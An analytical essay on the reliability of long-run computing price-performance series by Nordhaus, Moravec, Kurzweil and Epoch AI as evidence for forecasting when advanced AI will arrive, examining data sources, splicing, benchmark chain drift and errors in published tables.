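# How reliable are century-scale technology trend series as evidence for AI timelines?

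## Long computing series and their use in dating advanced AI

A long computing series tracks the cost or speed of calculation over many decades. The longest start with clerks doing sums by hand, pass through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes, and end with modern chips. The economist William Nordhaus built one of these in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He estimated that the price of a calculation, after inflation, fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006. Relative to wages, it fell by a factor of 73 trillion.

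Forecasters have extended curves like this one to estimate when computers will match the human brain, and so when advanced AI might arrive. The result is an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution. Even if computing has become trillions of times cheaper since 1850, whether that history can help date advanced AI depends on much more than the size of the fall.

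### Units and growth rates

Most of the charts show price-performance, the amount of computing that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The usual unit for modern chips is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts FLOP/s per dollar for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main hardware for training AI systems. It uses each chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs can fall well short of.

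Older machines have to be measured in cruder units, such as millions of instructions per second (MIPS), which counts the elementary commands a processor carries out. To cover the period before computers, Nordhaus defines one unit of computer power as that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

Authors usually plot these series on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant percentage makes a straight line. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The logarithmic growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the field, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. One year multiplies it by 1.49, and the same rate has several equivalent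 forms:

- log₁₀(1.49) ≈ 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten in about 5.8 years
- ln(1.49) ≈ 0.40, the logarithmic growth rate
- 0.69 / 0.40 ≈ 1.7 years, the doubling time

Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates as percentages, which are easy to confuse with ordinary annual growth rates. His 45% yearly fall in price from 1945 to 1955 is faster than Epoch AI's 49%, because a logarithmic rate of 0.45 multiplies performance per dollar by 1.57 each year, compared with 1.49 for Epoch AI's rate.

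### The main series

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, assembled the data behind several of the best-known charts. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, plotted about 150 machines by the MIPS that $1,000 would buy. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil drew a similar chart for his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and its source note, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, lists Moravec's data alongside computer chronologies, magazines and histories. A companion chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, uses the same sources and extends the curve to the end of this century.

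Koh and Magee (2006) collected figures for computing speed, storage and data transmission. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) later reanalysed these figures in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, using only the machines that set a new record. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wanted to know when computers could simulate a brain, and AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares Sandberg and Bostrom's growth rates with those of the other long series. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* is a shorter, more recent series. It averages over the AI chips sold in each quarter and gives more weight to the chips on which buyers spent more.

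| Author | Years covered | Unit | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1900–1997 | MIPS per $1,000 | His own list of about 150 machines |
| Kurzweil, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* | 1890 census to about 2000 | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Chronologies, magazines, histories and Moravec's data |
| Nordhaus | 1850–2006 | Price per unit of computer power, 2006 dollars | 253 devices, from army manuals, earlier studies and new historical research |
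| Koh and Magee (2006) | 1890s to early 2000s | MIPS, and MIPS per 2004 dollar | Largely Moravec, with additions |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | 1940s to early 2000s | MIPS and FLOP/s per 2007 dollar | John McCallum's list of processor prices |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar | Its own estimates of sales and prices for 24 chips |

Several rows draw on the same earlier sources, so agreement between, for example, Kurzweil's series and Koh and Magee's is weaker confirmation than it looks. The series also use different units. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operand so that it can compare chips that work at different precisions, but no such figure exists for mechanical calculators.

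None of these series is Moore's law, although people often use the name for all of them. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors in a given area of chip was doubling every year, and he later forecast slower growth. Price-performance depends not only on transistor density but also on the machine's design and price. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001, computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would imply.

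### From a curve to a date

To turn a chart into a forecast, an author measures a past rate of improvement, assumes it will continue, and finds the year in which the curve crosses a threshold, such as an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) is a good example because it states the whole argument explicitly.

Moravec found that computing capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He then had to argue that this growth would continue for decades. Engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips were near their limits, as their features approached 3 micrometres across. The industry overcame every obstacle the engineers had listed, and progress sped up. Moravec discounted similar warnings from 1996 for this reason.

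Moravec based his threshold on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It performs about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. He reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense once that much computing cost about $1,000, and his curve reached that point in the 2020s.

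Errors in the data on machines, speeds and prices affect his measurement of the rate. So do errors in splicing together two series that measure different things, and errors in the deflator, the price or wage index that converts past money into constant money. These errors change the slope of the trend line or shift it up or down.

Even if every past data point is right, the assumption of continuity can fail because of a structural break, meaning a lasting change in the growth rate. Whether one occurs depends on the physics and economics of the next generation of chips. Moravec's reply that earlier alarms had proved false is a fair reason to discount the next alarm, but not much of a reason to expect a doubling every year. AI Impacts found that from about 2011 to 2017 the cheapest hardware improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. At Moravec's late-1990s pace, a tenfold improvement would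 have taken a little over three years.

Even a perfect series with a steady trend would give the wrong date if the threshold were wrong, and estimates of the threshold vary widely. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Kurzweil's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second for what it calls functional simulation of the brain, and also mentions a total of about 10¹⁹. The hundredfold gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ is far larger than the difference between instructions and calculations would explain. It adds nearly seven years to a forecast at one doubling a year, and more than eleven at Epoch AI's current rate.

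Moravec offered a check on his number. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's computing power to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the near-even match as support for his figure. But there is no independent evidence for that efficiency. One three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, and would have supported a figure for the brain ten times higher.

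### Three separate claims

People who cite these charts tend to conflate three claims: that computing improved greatly, that it improved at a steady rate, and that this rate can be used to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

The large long-run fall in the price of computing is well established. Nordhaus warns that estimates for some early machines differ by as much as a factor of three and that his figures before 1945 may contain large errors. But he estimates a total improvement of nearly 13 orders of magnitude, so even if his starting price were 100 times too high, computing would still have become about 70 billion times cheaper. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil gave a similar figure, a trillionfold gain per dollar over a century.

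Nordhaus's estimates do not show computing improving at a steady rate. Kurzweil wrote in *Turing's Prophecy* that every calculator and computer since 1890 makes "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart, but a total improvement cannot establish that, since it depends only on the first and last points of the curve. Nordhaus's total of 7 trillion comes to about 43 doublings, or one every 3.6 years if they are spread evenly from 1850 to 2006. But his regression finds almost no fall in price before 1945, and after 1945 the doubling time was always shorter than that average. It was longest from 1975 to 1985, at about 3.2 years, and was under one year from 1985 to 1995.

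Even most proponents of the long computing trend do not think its growth rate has been constant. Moravec labelled his own chart "faster than exponential". *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an extension of Kurzweil's chart, shows computing power per $1,000 doubling every two years across the early technologies and every year for the most recent 35 years. Nagy and colleagues formally tested six measures from Koh and Magee's data and rejected a constant exponential rate for all six. They could not rule out superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter, or a simple change from one constant rate to another. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

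Recent figures make the choice even harder. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reported Epoch AI's October 2024 estimate, which implies that price-performance doubles about every 2.6 years. Epoch AI's current estimate implies a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3, but the gains behind it came in a burst. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

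*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that doubling times of two to three years are poor guides to the future because Kurzweil's long trend has persisted. Its evidence is the original chart plus a single graphics card from 2023. One new point near the old curve is decent evidence that computing has not fallen far below the trend, but it is very little evidence about the growth rate of the last ten years, which forecasters need.

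Using the rate to date AI also assumes that a lack of cheap computing is what has held AI back. Moravec had evidence for this from robot vision, where he reported that 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS complex grey patches, and 100 MIPS a road. Abilities seemed to improve as computing power grew. But by his own account the data tailed off at around 10,000 MIPS, and his threshold for matching the brain is 10,000 times higher.

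In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast but that the existence of the software was "more controversial". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his date for a technological singularity as a hardware trend combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society. Grace (2015), also writing for AI Impacts, put then-current computing prices into Moravec's argument. If his estimate of the brain's computing power and her prices were right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have happened. It had not, so at least one of those conditions was false.

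Price-performance curves also leave out how much people spend on computing. Moravec observed that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, yet the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS throughout, because researchers went from machines costing $10 million in the mid-1960s to workstations costing $10,000 in the late 1980s. He used this to explain why AI had progressed so slowly, and the explanation is reasonable. Because of this drop in spending, even a perfect price-performance curve would have badly overstated the computing that AI researchers had in 1990.

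The gap has recently reversed. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, a year since 2020. Cheaper computing accounts for roughly 0.17 of those 0.7 orders of magnitude (the split is approximate because the chip figure starts only in 2023). Nearly all the rest comes from higher spending, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year.

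## Where the data points come from

Nordhaus's 2007 series is the best documented of the long ones, so its sources are the easiest to examine. For machines built between 1945 and 1961, Nordhaus relied mainly on US Army manuals that surveyed the computers then in use. He added performance estimates by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which run to 1966, and an online list of speeds and prices up to 2003 compiled by John McCallum. Nordhaus evaluated the newest machines himself.

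Nobody had published comparable surveys for the years before 1945. Nordhaus, with help from Eric Weese of Yale, searched histories and trade guides and found data on 32 technologies from before 1940. He considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them.

The threefold disagreements over early machines hardly affect the total improvement since 1850, but they greatly affect the improvement measured before the war. Nordhaus estimated the gain from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold error at either end is about half of that gain.

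### The evidence for the earliest machines

The series starts with a person adding by hand, and some of the evidence for that person's speed comes from a company that sold adding machines. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published a column of figures that an eight-dollar-a-week clerk could list and add in nine minutes. Beside it the company printed the same column from a Burroughs machine, which took a minute and a half. The company chose both the clerk and the task, which included writing the figures down as well as adding them.

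For the abacus, Nordhaus used a 1946 contest in Tokyo between the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan and a champion abacus user from the Ministry of Postal Administration. Each had to add 50 numbers of three to six digits, which Nordhaus notes is about as many digits as in the Burroughs test. The abacus user averaged 75 seconds and the calculator operator 120. Taken at face value, the results imply that an expert with an electric calculator in 1946 was slower than an ordinary clerk with a Burroughs in 1909, so probably either the Burroughs test overstated the machine's speed or the two tasks were less alike than the digit count suggests.

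Nordhaus concluded that a champion abacus user was about 4.5 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. But Japanese licensing requirements from the 1950s implied that a user with the lowest grade was only about 10% faster. His charts use the novice figure, so the abacus's data point would be about four times as high if he had used the champion's.

The manual baseline is based on the Burroughs book, Moravec's estimates and Nordhaus's own tests, and it changed between versions of the paper. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), a draft of the 2007 article, defined it as adding two five-digit numbers in 10 seconds and multiplying them in two minutes. The baseline in the 2007 article is nearly one and a half times as fast.

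The 2002 draft has an appendix on 187 devices. Its notes, mostly by Weese, are unusually frank about gaps in the data. For example, the speed listed for the 1919 Victor adding machine comes from a 1940 trade guide that gave only two speeds for all adding machines. The appendix gives the same figure, 0.3 additions a second, for a 1905 Burroughs and a 1935 Marchant calculator. Reusing a typical speed may account for some of the apparent lack of progress before the war.

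Prices were often harder to find than speeds. Weese could establish only that EDSAC, a computer completed at Cambridge in 1949, cost between £2,500 and $1 million, so Nordhaus used Moravec's figure of $100,000. The price listed for the Zuse Z1, a German machine from 1938, is the cost of rebuilding it in 1989. The price of its successor, the Z3, leaves out labour because Konrad Zuse built it himself. For the Harvard Mark I, one historian gave $200,000 and another $500,000. Nordhaus also included operating costs, but according to the notes, the staffing estimate for one British computer, the LEO II, rests on almost no evidence and should not be used.

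### What Nordhaus took from Moravec

An earlier draft of *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) drew "heavily" on Moravec's data and took some from Kurzweil. The original sources did not explain the figures for the earliest machines, and Nordhaus reported that "inquiries to the authors produced no useful responses". He and Weese found at least partial performance data for 10 of the 18 earliest systems.

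Checking the figures changed some of them a lot. In July 2001, Nordhaus estimated that the Adding Tabulator, a punched-card machine from 1907, did calculations at about half the cost of doing them by hand. In March 2002, he put it at one eighteenth of the cost of hand calculation. This ninefold revision in less than eight months is well outside the factor of three he gave for disagreements over performance, though the cost estimate also depends on prices.

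Six of the 20 pre-1940 entries in the 2002 appendix still came straight from Moravec, and they look odd. For 1919, Nordhaus lists both the Victor, which Weese had researched, and an IBM tabulator taken from Moravec. The IBM machine costs 25 times as much for the same amount of computing.

Moravec also supplied five of the six machines dated between 1911 and 1929. By his figures, all five were more expensive to calculate with than a clerk paid 1890 wages. This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 780,000 calculating machines that manufacturers made between 1911 and 1920. Businesses may have valued accuracy or printed records, but it seems more likely that at least some of the figures are wrong. If he overstated their costs, progress before 1940 looks slower than it was, because these machines fall in the later part of the pre-war period.

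### Which machines to include

Nordhaus included every device for which he could find minimal price and performance data. Koh and Magee kept only machines that beat all earlier ones. Nagy and colleagues followed the same rule and defend it as a way to deal with incomplete records, because missing data on mediocre machines makes no difference if only the best machine at each date matters.

The choice of which machines to include can change even the direction of the trend. When Nordhaus fitted a line to all the machines in his 2002 appendix, he found that the cost of computing rose 1.5% a year before 1940. If we keep only the machines that set a new low, the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls from $6,800 in 1857 to $889 in 1907, or about 4% a year, and no machine beats the 1907 figure until 1942.

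That 1907 record belongs to the Adding Tabulator, the machine whose relative cost Nordhaus had just revised ninefold. In his 2001 figures it was nowhere near the record, which was held by an 1895 calculator called the Millionaire. The main weakness of using only record-setters is that errors don't cancel as they tend to in an average. An error that makes a machine look too cheap can turn it into a record and exclude later machines whose figures are correct, while an error that makes a machine look too expensive only removes that machine. A single bad entry can therefore shape decades of the curve.

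Series that track the cheapest available hardware have the same problem. AI Impacts spent about half an hour trying to substantiate the 2015 entry in a Wikipedia table of the cheapest equipment that could reach a billion FLOP/s, and failed. The listed price was less than a tenth of the prices AI Impacts had found elsewhere.

Another option is to pick a few typical machines for each era. Nordhaus also tried this, and found that price-performance grew 56% a year from 1960 to 1970, compared with 30% when he used all the machines. The choice could matter this much because the cost of computing varied widely even among machines from the same year. His appendix includes two computers from 1960, Digital's PDP-1 and IBM's 1620, and the same amount of computing cost about 225 times as much on the IBM.

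The two methods also differ for 1940 to 1950, where typical machines give 25.5% a year and the full sample gives 66.8%, but most of this gap seems to come from how the typical machines were dated. The cost of computing on Nordhaus's typical machines fell by a factor of 109 between the two dates, which over ten years would be 60% a year. The 25.5% figure fits only if the two groups were about 20 years apart, so the machines he labelled "1940" were probably much older on average.

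The kind of machine also changes over time. Many of the 1940s entries are one-off laboratory or military projects, while all five machines from 1998 onwards are Dells. This is reasonable if the aim is to track what a calculation cost at the time, since nobody could buy a mass-produced computer in 1946. But part of the measured improvement therefore comes from the move to mass production. Nordhaus left supercomputers out of his recent calculations, and including them would have raised the average cost. IBM's $50 million Blue Horizon cost about ten times as much per unit of performance as the company's personal computers.

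### Why agreement between series is weak evidence

Nordhaus's 2001 figures, like Koh and Magee's series, came largely from Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom used McCallum's list, which AI Impacts found does not appear to draw directly on Moravec. But by 2007 Nordhaus was also using McCallum's list, so his series overlaps with Sandberg and Bostrom's too.

Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended Koh and Magee's series to 2014. AI Impacts found that price-performance since the 1940s had grown tenfold about every five years in both this extended series and Nordhaus's, but the two share much of their data. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 5.6 years is better evidence, although AI Impacts suspected that their data also came from similar sources. The post-war trend is still fairly secure, mainly because the army surveys and published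 prices behind it are good, and the agreement between the three series adds only a little support.

For the years before the war, even the related series disagree.

| Series | Machines included | Yearly change in computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 draft | All, to 1940 | −0.8% |
| Nordhaus, 2002 draft | All, to 1940 | −1.5% |
| Nordhaus, 2002 draft | Record-setters only, 1857–1939 | +2.5% |
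| Nordhaus, 2007 | All, to 1945 | +0.6% |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, from Koh and Magee | Mainly record-setters, 48 years before the 1940s | +12% |

The record-setter figure for Nordhaus is calculated from his appendix. The last row converts AI Impacts' reading of Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart, 2.4 orders of magnitude in 48 years, to an annual rate. Over 48 years, computing per dollar grows about 250-fold at 12% a year but by only a third at 0.6% a year.

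The gap is too large to be statistical noise, because the standard error on Nordhaus's 2007 estimate is only one percentage point. Counting only record-setting machines explains some of it, but doing so with Nordhaus's data gives a growth rate of just 2.5%. The rest presumably comes from differences in the years covered and in the figures for individual machines. It is better to treat the pre-war growth rate as unknown, somewhere between roughly zero and 12%, than to pick one of these series.

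### Errors in the published charts and tables

AI Impacts noticed that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's 2001 cost chart differed from other sources, including Moravec, by about seven orders of magnitude. It later published the underlying numbers in its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, with a warning that it had not investigated the discrepancy. It checked the copied data only by graphing them and seeing that the graph looked similar to the original.

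The July 2001 draft suggests a likely explanation for the discrepancy that AI Impacts found. Nordhaus labelled the axis as the cost per MIPS, which sounds like the price of a machine that runs at 1 MIPS. But his data table gives the cost of a million calculations, or about one second's work for such a machine. For ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, his figures imply that 1 MIPS of capacity would have cost about $1.9 billion, while a million calculations cost $185. The first figure is about ten million times the second, which matches the size of the discrepancy.

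If this is the cause, the slope of the chart is right and only the label is wrong. The error would not affect a forecaster who used only the growth rate, but one who read a price off the axis and compared it with the cost of matching the brain would be off by seven orders of magnitude.

Kurzweil's data are harder to check. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the sources for his chart of calculations per second per $1,000 from 1900 to 2010, or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation. They used Koh and Magee's data instead, which came largely from Moravec. When Nagy and colleagues used Koh and Magee's tables, they left out a 2001 AlphaServer entry after Magee confirmed that its data were incorrect.

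Nordhaus's 2007 article also appears to contain two misprints in a table of typical costs by decade. One is the 1950s cost of a million units of computer power, printed as $76.40. The table gives $25.70 for the 1940s and about 3 cents for the 1960s. The next table, derived from this one, has the cost falling by 39% a year from the 1940s to the 1950s and by 43% a year from then to the 1960s, both as logarithmic rates. These rates fit a 1950s cost of about 76 cents, so the printed figure is 100 times too high, probably because of a wrong sign in the exponent.

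The same check reveals a smaller error in the 1980s figure for the labour cost of computation, which appears to be ten times too high. The growth rates fit the corrected values, so the mistakes probably happened in typesetting or copying and did not affect his analysis. But a new dataset that used the printed costs would show computing becoming three times as expensive between the 1940s and the 1950s.

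## Joining machines that did different tasks

Even if every speed and price in a series is right, the series must still put a clerk, a tabulator and a Dell on one scale, and no single task suits all three. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the US government used for the 1890 census, could only count punched cards, not subtract, multiply or divide. In an 1889 test it counted 10,491 cards in five and a half hours. Nordhaus rated recent machines on programs that a clerk could not finish in a lifetime, including image recognition, chess and simulations of the forces between quarks.

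Addition comes closest to a universal task, because almost every device can do it and commercial machines before the Second World War did little else. But it is a small part of what computers do. In the Gibson mix, an early estimate of how often programs used each kind of instruction, all arithmetic made up only 19% of the total, while loading and storing data made up 31%, according to the copy on Surf Wiki.

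Nordhaus therefore changed his measure as the machines changed, from addition time to instructions per second and then to suites of test programs, and rescaled each measure to fit the others.

### Moravec's formula

To put the early calculators on the same scale as computers, Nordhaus used a formula from Moravec that estimates how much information a machine delivers per second:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

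Memory and word length are in bits, and a word is the longest number the machine handles in one step. The formula's numerator approximates the information in each operation. The denominator is the average time per operation in seconds, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For machines that could not multiply, Nordhaus assumed that the operator added repeatedly.

For a person working by hand, he put the memory at 3.32 bits, which is the information in one decimal digit. A five-digit number is then a word of 16.6 bits. With 7 seconds for an addition and 80 for a multiplication:

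- information per operation: 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0 bits
- average time: (7 × 7 + 80) / 8 = 16.1 seconds
- power: 16.0 / 16.1 ≈ 1

So hand calculation comes out at one unit of computer power, as Nordhaus intended.

ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second. A mailing-list post, *Check out the IBM Pluggable Sequence Relay Calculator*, gives its multiplication speed as 357 a second and its original memory as 20 ten-digit numbers. That is 664 bits of memory and a word of 33.2 bits:

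- information per operation: 6 + 9.4 + 16.6 = 32.0 bits
- average time: (7 × 0.0002 + 0.0028) / 8 = 0.000525 seconds
- power: 32.0 / 0.000525 ≈ 61,000

ENIAC's speed accounts for a factor of about 31,000, and its longer numbers and larger memory double that. The doubling seems fair, since a clerk would need about twice as long to add ten-digit numbers. But the formula leaves out the time to set up a problem, which on ENIAC meant rewiring the machine.

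The seven-to-one weighting of additions to multiplications hardly affects ENIAC's advantage over a person, though it looks arbitrary and the Gibson mix has only about three additions per multiplication. ENIAC was 35,000 times as fast as a person at adding and 29,000 times as fast at multiplying, so changing the weights to three to one lowers its advantage by only 3%. Weights become important when machines improve much faster at some tasks than at others, as happened later.

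Authors who use the same formula can still disagree about how fast the early machines were. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, wrote that calculators had become a thousand times faster than manual methods by 1940. Nordhaus estimated that the best pre-war machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in their figures for individual machines.

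### Instructions per second, Knight's index and SPEC

For computers, the simplest alternative is millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A processor with a 10 MHz clock that needs two clock cycles per instruction runs at 5 MIPS. In his 2002 draft, Nordhaus compared rating computers this way to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed, fuel economy and safety. MIPS counts a division the same as an addition, and doesn't account for the length of the numbers. A 32-bit processor needs at least two instructions to add a pair of 64-bit numbers, so it can have the same MIPS as a 64-bit processor while doing half as many of these additions.

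Later "MIPS" ratings compared a machine's speed with that of a VAX 11/780, a Digital Equipment Corporation computer, instead of counting instructions. Testers defined the VAX as a 1-MIPS machine, ran a short program called Dhrystone, written in 1984, and divided each machine's result by the VAX's.

Kenneth Knight's index took more of the machine into account. According to *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), Knight used about 30 characteristics of each system, and his two papers cover 225 computers up to 1963 and another 63 up to 1967. He also recorded the mix of operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs, but Nordhaus could find no trace of those records.

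In Nordhaus's summary, Knight's index of computing power multiplies word length (minus 7) by memory and divides by the time spent on calculation, input and output. His 2002 draft takes the square root of the whole expression, but his 2007 article does not. Neither version can be quite right, because doubling a machine's memory doubles its power if there is no root, and a machine that does everything twice as fast is only 1.41 times as powerful if there is one. Knight probably applied a root to the memory term alone, which would avoid both problems.

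Knight's index and Moravec's formula differ most in how they treat memory. The median memory in Nordhaus's data grew 27-fold between the 1950s and the 1960s. With 32-bit words, that growth raises a machine's power by 13% in Moravec's formula, which uses the logarithm of memory, and more than fivefold in Knight's index, which uses the square root. Knight calibrated his index to the performance of real machines, so it is probably the better guide for this period, but a series that switches between the two measures can show growth that comes from the switch itself.

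For the newest machines, Nordhaus used benchmark suites, which time a computer on a set of complete programs. The best known come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium. Its first suite, in October 1989, had ten programs. A machine's score on each program was the time a VAX 11/780 took to run it divided by the time the tested machine took, according to Microprocessor Report's *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*.

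A fixed suite soon goes out of date. SPEC released new versions in 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and, most recently, May 2026. Each has different programs and a different scale, so a series that covers all seven suites needs six joins.

### Splices and chain drift

A splice joins two scales through a machine that has a score on both. To connect SPEC's 2017 and 2006 suites, Coyle and Hampton used a Cisco server that scored 9.86 for integer speed on the newer suite and 83 on the older one. They multiplied every score on the 2017 suite by 83/9.86, or about 8.4. A machine that scores 19.72 on the 2017 suite, twice the Cisco's score, therefore gets 166 on the 2006 scale.

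This assumes that the second machine would also be twice as fast on the 2006 programs. Suppose it would score only 125 on the 2006 suite, because it has a larger fast memory that helps with the newer programs but not the older ones. A splice through this machine would use a factor of 125/19.72, or 6.3. The choice of machine alone would then make every later computer's score 25% lower than in a splice through the Cisco.

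Chain drift is the build-up of such errors over many joins. Four joins that are each 25% too low put the last machines at less than a third of their correct level. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel, and on a logarithmic scale the typical error after four joins would be only twice that of one join.

There are two reasons to expect the errors in a chained index to be in the same direction, overstating how much faster computers became at the older tasks. First, compiler writers tune their products to a benchmark while it is in use, as they did with matrix300, a program in the first SPEC suite. Scores on the old suite are therefore inflated by the time a new one arrives, which makes the conversion factor too high, along with every score that depends on it. Second, Coyle and Hampton suspect that new machines would have a smaller lead over old ones on older programs, which need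 less memory.

SPEC advises against general conversions, warning in its guide to the 2006 suite that "there is no universal formula for all systems". Coyle and Hampton quote this warning but took their conversion factors from Robert Munafo's website, *The SPEC Benchmarks*. The same Cisco server gives a factor of 8.4 between the 2017 and 2006 suites for integer speed but only 1.3 for floating-point speed, probably because the newer floating-point tests can use many processor cores at once. One of the older links relies on a Sun server that ran different operating systems in the two tests.

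Converting between two versions of a benchmark works better with many machines than with one. *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a model to all the computers with results on both versions. If the two sets of scores are closely correlated, the conversion is reliable. The scatter also shows how uncertain the conversion is, which can't be estimated from a single machine.

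The longest join, from hand calculation to modern computers, was also one of the least stable. Nordhaus's 2007 article rated the VAX 11/780 at about 150 million times the performance of a person. His 2002 draft implies 12 million or 27 million, depending on which of its two figures for hand calculation we use. The 2007 article assumed a faster clerk, which should have lowered the ratio, but the ratio rose at least fivefold.

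One likely cause is how the draft scaled Moravec's formula. The draft describes a machine that should have a power of one million units, but the printed formula gives about 31 million for that machine's speed and memory. An error like this adds a step to the series at the join but doesn't change the growth rates on either side. It therefore has a large effect on the total improvement since 1850 and little effect on a trend fitted only to recent computers.

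### What an ideal index would weigh

In principle, economists know how to deal with changing tasks. An ideal index would track the cost of each task people use computers for and weight it by spending on that task. Nordhaus suggests a Törnqvist index, which averages the logarithmic changes in the tasks' costs, weighting each task by the average of its shares of spending at the start and end of the period.

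For example, suppose users spend 80% of their computing budget on word processing and 20% on simulation, and these shares stay constant. The cost of word processing halves once, while the cost of simulation halves four times, to a sixteenth. Weighted by spending, the average is 1.6 halvings, so computing becomes about 3 times cheaper. With equal weights, the average is 2.5 halvings, and computing appears to become 5.7 times cheaper.

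SPEC weights its programs equally, taking a geometric mean of their scores. The programs include physics simulations that Nordhaus thought were probably "not part of the family computer hour". He thought the weighted MIPS ratings of the mainframe era came closest to the ideal. Their weights came from real use, as recorded in computer centres' logs of the instructions they ran, although they measured how often programs used an instruction rather than what the result was worth.

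Nobody has the spending data for a longer series. Nordhaus found almost no information on the mix of applications over time or on what each was worth. Economists often avoid the problem with hedonic indexes, which price a computer's features instead of its output, but most of those features go back only a few decades.

Coyle and Hampton's attempt to combine ordinary processors with GPUs shows how much the weights can matter. They did not know how much of the world's computing ran on each, so they tried several assumptions. When they assumed that GPUs' share of use grew from 1% in 2006 to 5% by 2022, the cost of computing fell by about a quarter from 2015 to 2022. With the same underlying speeds and prices, it fell by nearly three quarters when they assumed that the GPU share reached 50%.

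### Nordhaus's checks on his index

Nordhaus and Weese tested whether different benchmarks would give similar growth rates. They found 30 personal computers from December 1998 to November 1999 with scores on both SYSmark98 and WorldBench, two tests based on ordinary office software. The logarithms of the two scores had a correlation of 0.962. But performance per dollar grew at 38% a year on SYSmark98 and 24% on WorldBench, both as logarithmic rates.

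Two scores can be highly correlated and still grow at different rates. If one score were always the square of the other, their logarithms would be perfectly correlated, but one would grow twice as fast. Part of the gap could be noise, since the sample covers only 11 months and each rate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. But using the same machines removes some of that noise from the comparison. Nordhaus also found differences of up to 17% when both tests ran the same three programs on six identical machines. He asked the publishers about these differences but got no explanation.

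A second comparison found closer agreement. Across seven machines from the mid-1990s, performance grew 67% a year as measured by SPEC and 66% as measured by WorldBench. This is reassuring, but with so few machines it is not very strong evidence.

The longest comparison covers 1992 to 2002. Nordhaus spliced several versions of WorldBench into one series and found growth of 52% a year in performance per dollar, compared with 62% for his own index. Compounded continuously over the decade, those rates imply a 180-fold improvement on WorldBench and a nearly 500-fold improvement on his index, a gap of about 2.7 times. The standard errors are only two or three percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two series use different machines, and WorldBench has splices of its own, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the choice of tasks.

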